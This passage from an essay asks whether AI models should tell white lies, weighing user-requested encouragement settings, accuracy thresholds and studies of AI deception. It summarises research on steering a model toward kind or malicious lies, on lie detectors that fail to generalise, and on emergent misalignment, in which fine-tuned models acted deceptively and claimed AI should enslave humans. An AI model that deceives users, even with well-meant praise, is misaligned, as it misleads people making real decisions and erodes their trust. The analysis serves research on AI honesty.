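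### Letting users ask for encouragement

A developer could instead let users choose, by offering a setting that asks for encouragement. Praise that a user has requested need not be a lie. Yudkowsky's fuller statement of the rule against falsehood covers only contexts where people will probably go on believing that the speaker means what he says. If the poet turns on the setting, asks for a pep talk and knows that he would get one for any poem, the praise doesn't deceive him. Anthropic's exception for falsehoods that users ask for is based on much the same idea.

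But a setting, unlike a single request, can stay on after the user has forgotten it. Suppose the poet turns it on in March, after a bad week, and no longer remembers it in June, when he asks whether his poems are ready to print. If the assistant says they are wonderful, he will probably mistake this for its opinion, even though he once agreed to hear such praise, and he may pay for five hundred copies. The developer could reduce this risk by making the setting expire after each conversation, or by showing a reminder beside the praise.

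Some users might ask the assistant to lie to them whenever it would help, without telling them when it is lying. They would have consented to these lies but would still be deceived, and Korsgaard doesn't think consent is enough to excuse a lie.

Users would probably still get some comfort from the praise even if they knew it was a performance, as they did in Fogg and Nass's experiment. People who want honest criticism could leave the setting off. However, it would not help users who would welcome a white lie but never think to ask for one. The praise could also mislead other people, for example if a founder showed it to an investor as an independent opinion.

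The participant who wanted the truth at home and a lie at the bar suggests a better setting, in which the assistant is honest while the user can still change something and kind afterwards. This is close to Levine's test, except that the user has chosen it. The assistant would still have to work out whether the user could change anything.

### How accurate would the assistant have to be?

If neither a list nor a setting decides the matter, the assistant has to judge each case. Suppose a justified white lie gains 2 units compared with the best honest reply, and an unjustified one loses 10. If a share *q* of the lies it tells are justified, the average effect of a lie is

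2*q* − 10(1 − *q*).

This is positive only when *q* is greater than 10/12, so allowing the lies does more good than harm only if more than 5 in 6 of them are justified. If honest tact already provides most of the comfort, so that a justified lie gains only 1 unit, the threshold rises to 10 in 11. If the gain is a fifth of a unit, the threshold is 50 in 51. These figures leave out the harm from lost trust.

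An assistant can miss the threshold even if it usually judges correctly. Suppose 1,000 people ask it for feedback on something they have made, the truth would disappoint all of them, and a white lie would be justified for 300.

| How the assistant behaves | Justified lies told | Unjustified lies told | Net effect | Comfort missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Judges 90% of both groups correctly | 270 | 70 | −160 | 60 |
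| Judges 95% of both groups correctly | 285 | 35 | +220 | 30 |
| Lies only when very sure | 150 | 14 | +160 | 300 |
| Always judges correctly | 300 | 0 | +600 | 0 |

With 90% accuracy, only 270 of the assistant's 340 lies (79%) are justified, and a ban would be better. Unjustified cases are more common than justified ones, so even a low error rate produces many bad lies. At about 92% accuracy, the assistant would do as well as a ban.

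The last column shows the opposite error. A ban never ruins anyone through a white lie, but it deprives 300 people of 2 units each, a real loss of 600 units even though nobody will complain about it. An assistant that lies only when very sure misses half the justified cases and still does better than a ban. So it doesn't need to recognise every harmless white lie, as long as it very rarely mistakes a dangerous one for harmless.

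### Can models tell which white lies do good?

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models understand white lies. The researchers wrote 100 conversations in which somebody tells a white lie and the other characters know different parts of the truth. In the classic story that inspired the test, Helen wants a rabbit, but her parents give her encyclopedias and she tells them the books are just what she wanted. The researchers asked the models whether a statement was true, why the speaker had made it and which characters could detect the lie.

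Twelve people each answered some of the questions, and their combined score was above 85% on every task, which no model came close to matching. The best model got less than half right when it had to recognise both that a statement was false and that the speaker meant it kindly. DeepSeek-V3 picked the right motive from a list of options 75% of the time, but explained it correctly in its own words only 26% to 36% of the time, depending on the scoring method. GPT-4o fell from 54% to between 17% and 27%. Models did best with stock examples, such as telling a child that Santa is real.

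The models were especially poor at listing everyone who knew enough to detect the lie. GPT-4o was right less than 10% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 between 19% and 39%, depending on how openly the characters had discussed the truth. This weakness is worrying in an assistant that tells white lies, because a listener who discovers the lie may lose both the comfort it gave and some trust in the assistant.

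The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do much better. But even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell which white lies do good, because the test measures whether it understands someone else's lie, not whether the lie helped. A model could understand why a friend would praise a poem and still not know that the poet is about to have it printed. It could ask him whether he can still make changes, but a poet who knows the policy may guess that the model is deciding whether to lie.

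Perhaps developers could control white lies by adjusting a model's internal activity. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. They gave it pairs of prompts, one designed to produce a white lie and the other a malicious one, and measured the difference in its internal activity. By adding or subtracting this difference while the model wrote, they could push it towards one kind of lie or the other. The table shows how often the model told each kind of lie when prompted to.

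| Kind of lie | No push | Pushed towards it | Pushed away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34% | 44% | 9% |
| Malicious | 56% | 71% | 5% |

In one example, the prompt told the model to be cruel about a burnt cake. When the researchers pushed it towards white lies, it compared the baker to a pastry chef from Paris instead.

So the model seems to represent kind and cruel lies differently, though each figure rests on only 100 test items. But a developer needs to separate kind lies that help from kind lies that do damage. The researchers define white lies by the speaker's good intentions, so telling the founder that her weak plan is brilliant would count as one, just like praising the cake.

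A developer who allowed some lies would also want to check that the assistant told no others. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, the detectors barely did better than models simply prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often beat them. Detecting only the forbidden lies would presumably be harder still, because the developer would have to judge whether each detected lie was one of the good ones, which a complete ban makes unnecessary.

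### Would training on kind lies make a model less honest elsewhere?

Some experimental evidence supports Anthropic's concern that narrow training can change a model's broader character. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues gave models extra training on examples of insecure code written without any warning to the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice, acting deceptively and asserting that AI should enslave humans.

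*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) applies the same approach to honesty, using tests that compare what a model says with what it appears to believe. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that in these experiments, making just 1% of the training examples bad could reduce honest behaviour by more than 20%. It argues that training a model to deny having preferences could have a similar effect if the denials misrepresent the model.

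These results came from harmful or otherwise bad training examples, and white lies might teach a model something else. It might learn to say false things whenever the truth is unwelcome, which would be dangerous when someone asks whether a mole looks cancerous. Or it might learn that it cares about people's feelings. Good behavior also seems able to spread from one subject to another. In *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a preliminary project from a Harvard course, training models on good answers about bioethics also improved their answers about environmental policy.

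A model trained to tell white lies about poems might also lie only about poems. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, an essay on LessWrong, raises the possibility that a model trained on falsehoods learns to match certain questions with certain false answers, without treating this as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly warns that simple training may produce a reflex rather than a deceptive strategy. A model with such a reflex could praise every poem and remain honest about moles, but it would be bad at choosing which poets to lie to. Allowing only the beneficial lies requires that judgement, which may make the habit of lying more likely to spread.

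The study of warmth by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher is closer to the case of kind lies, because its training examples were friendly rather than harmful. The errors this training added may have been mistakes rather than lies, but they suggest that well-meant training examples are not enough to keep a model accurate.

Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of a model on the same weak poems. One would learn to give unrequested false praise, one to give false praise when the user had asked for it, and one to be tactful but honest. The researchers would then compare how honestly the copies answered medical questions and reported their own mistakes. The work on insecure code gives some reason to expect the first two copies to differ. Models trained to write insecure code did not show the broad misbehaviour when the users in the training examples had asked for such code.

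If praise works the same way, an encouragement setting is the safest way to allow some well-meant falsehoods and the least likely to deceive anyone. But it can't help a poet who sincerely asks, five minutes before his reading, what the assistant thinks of his poem.
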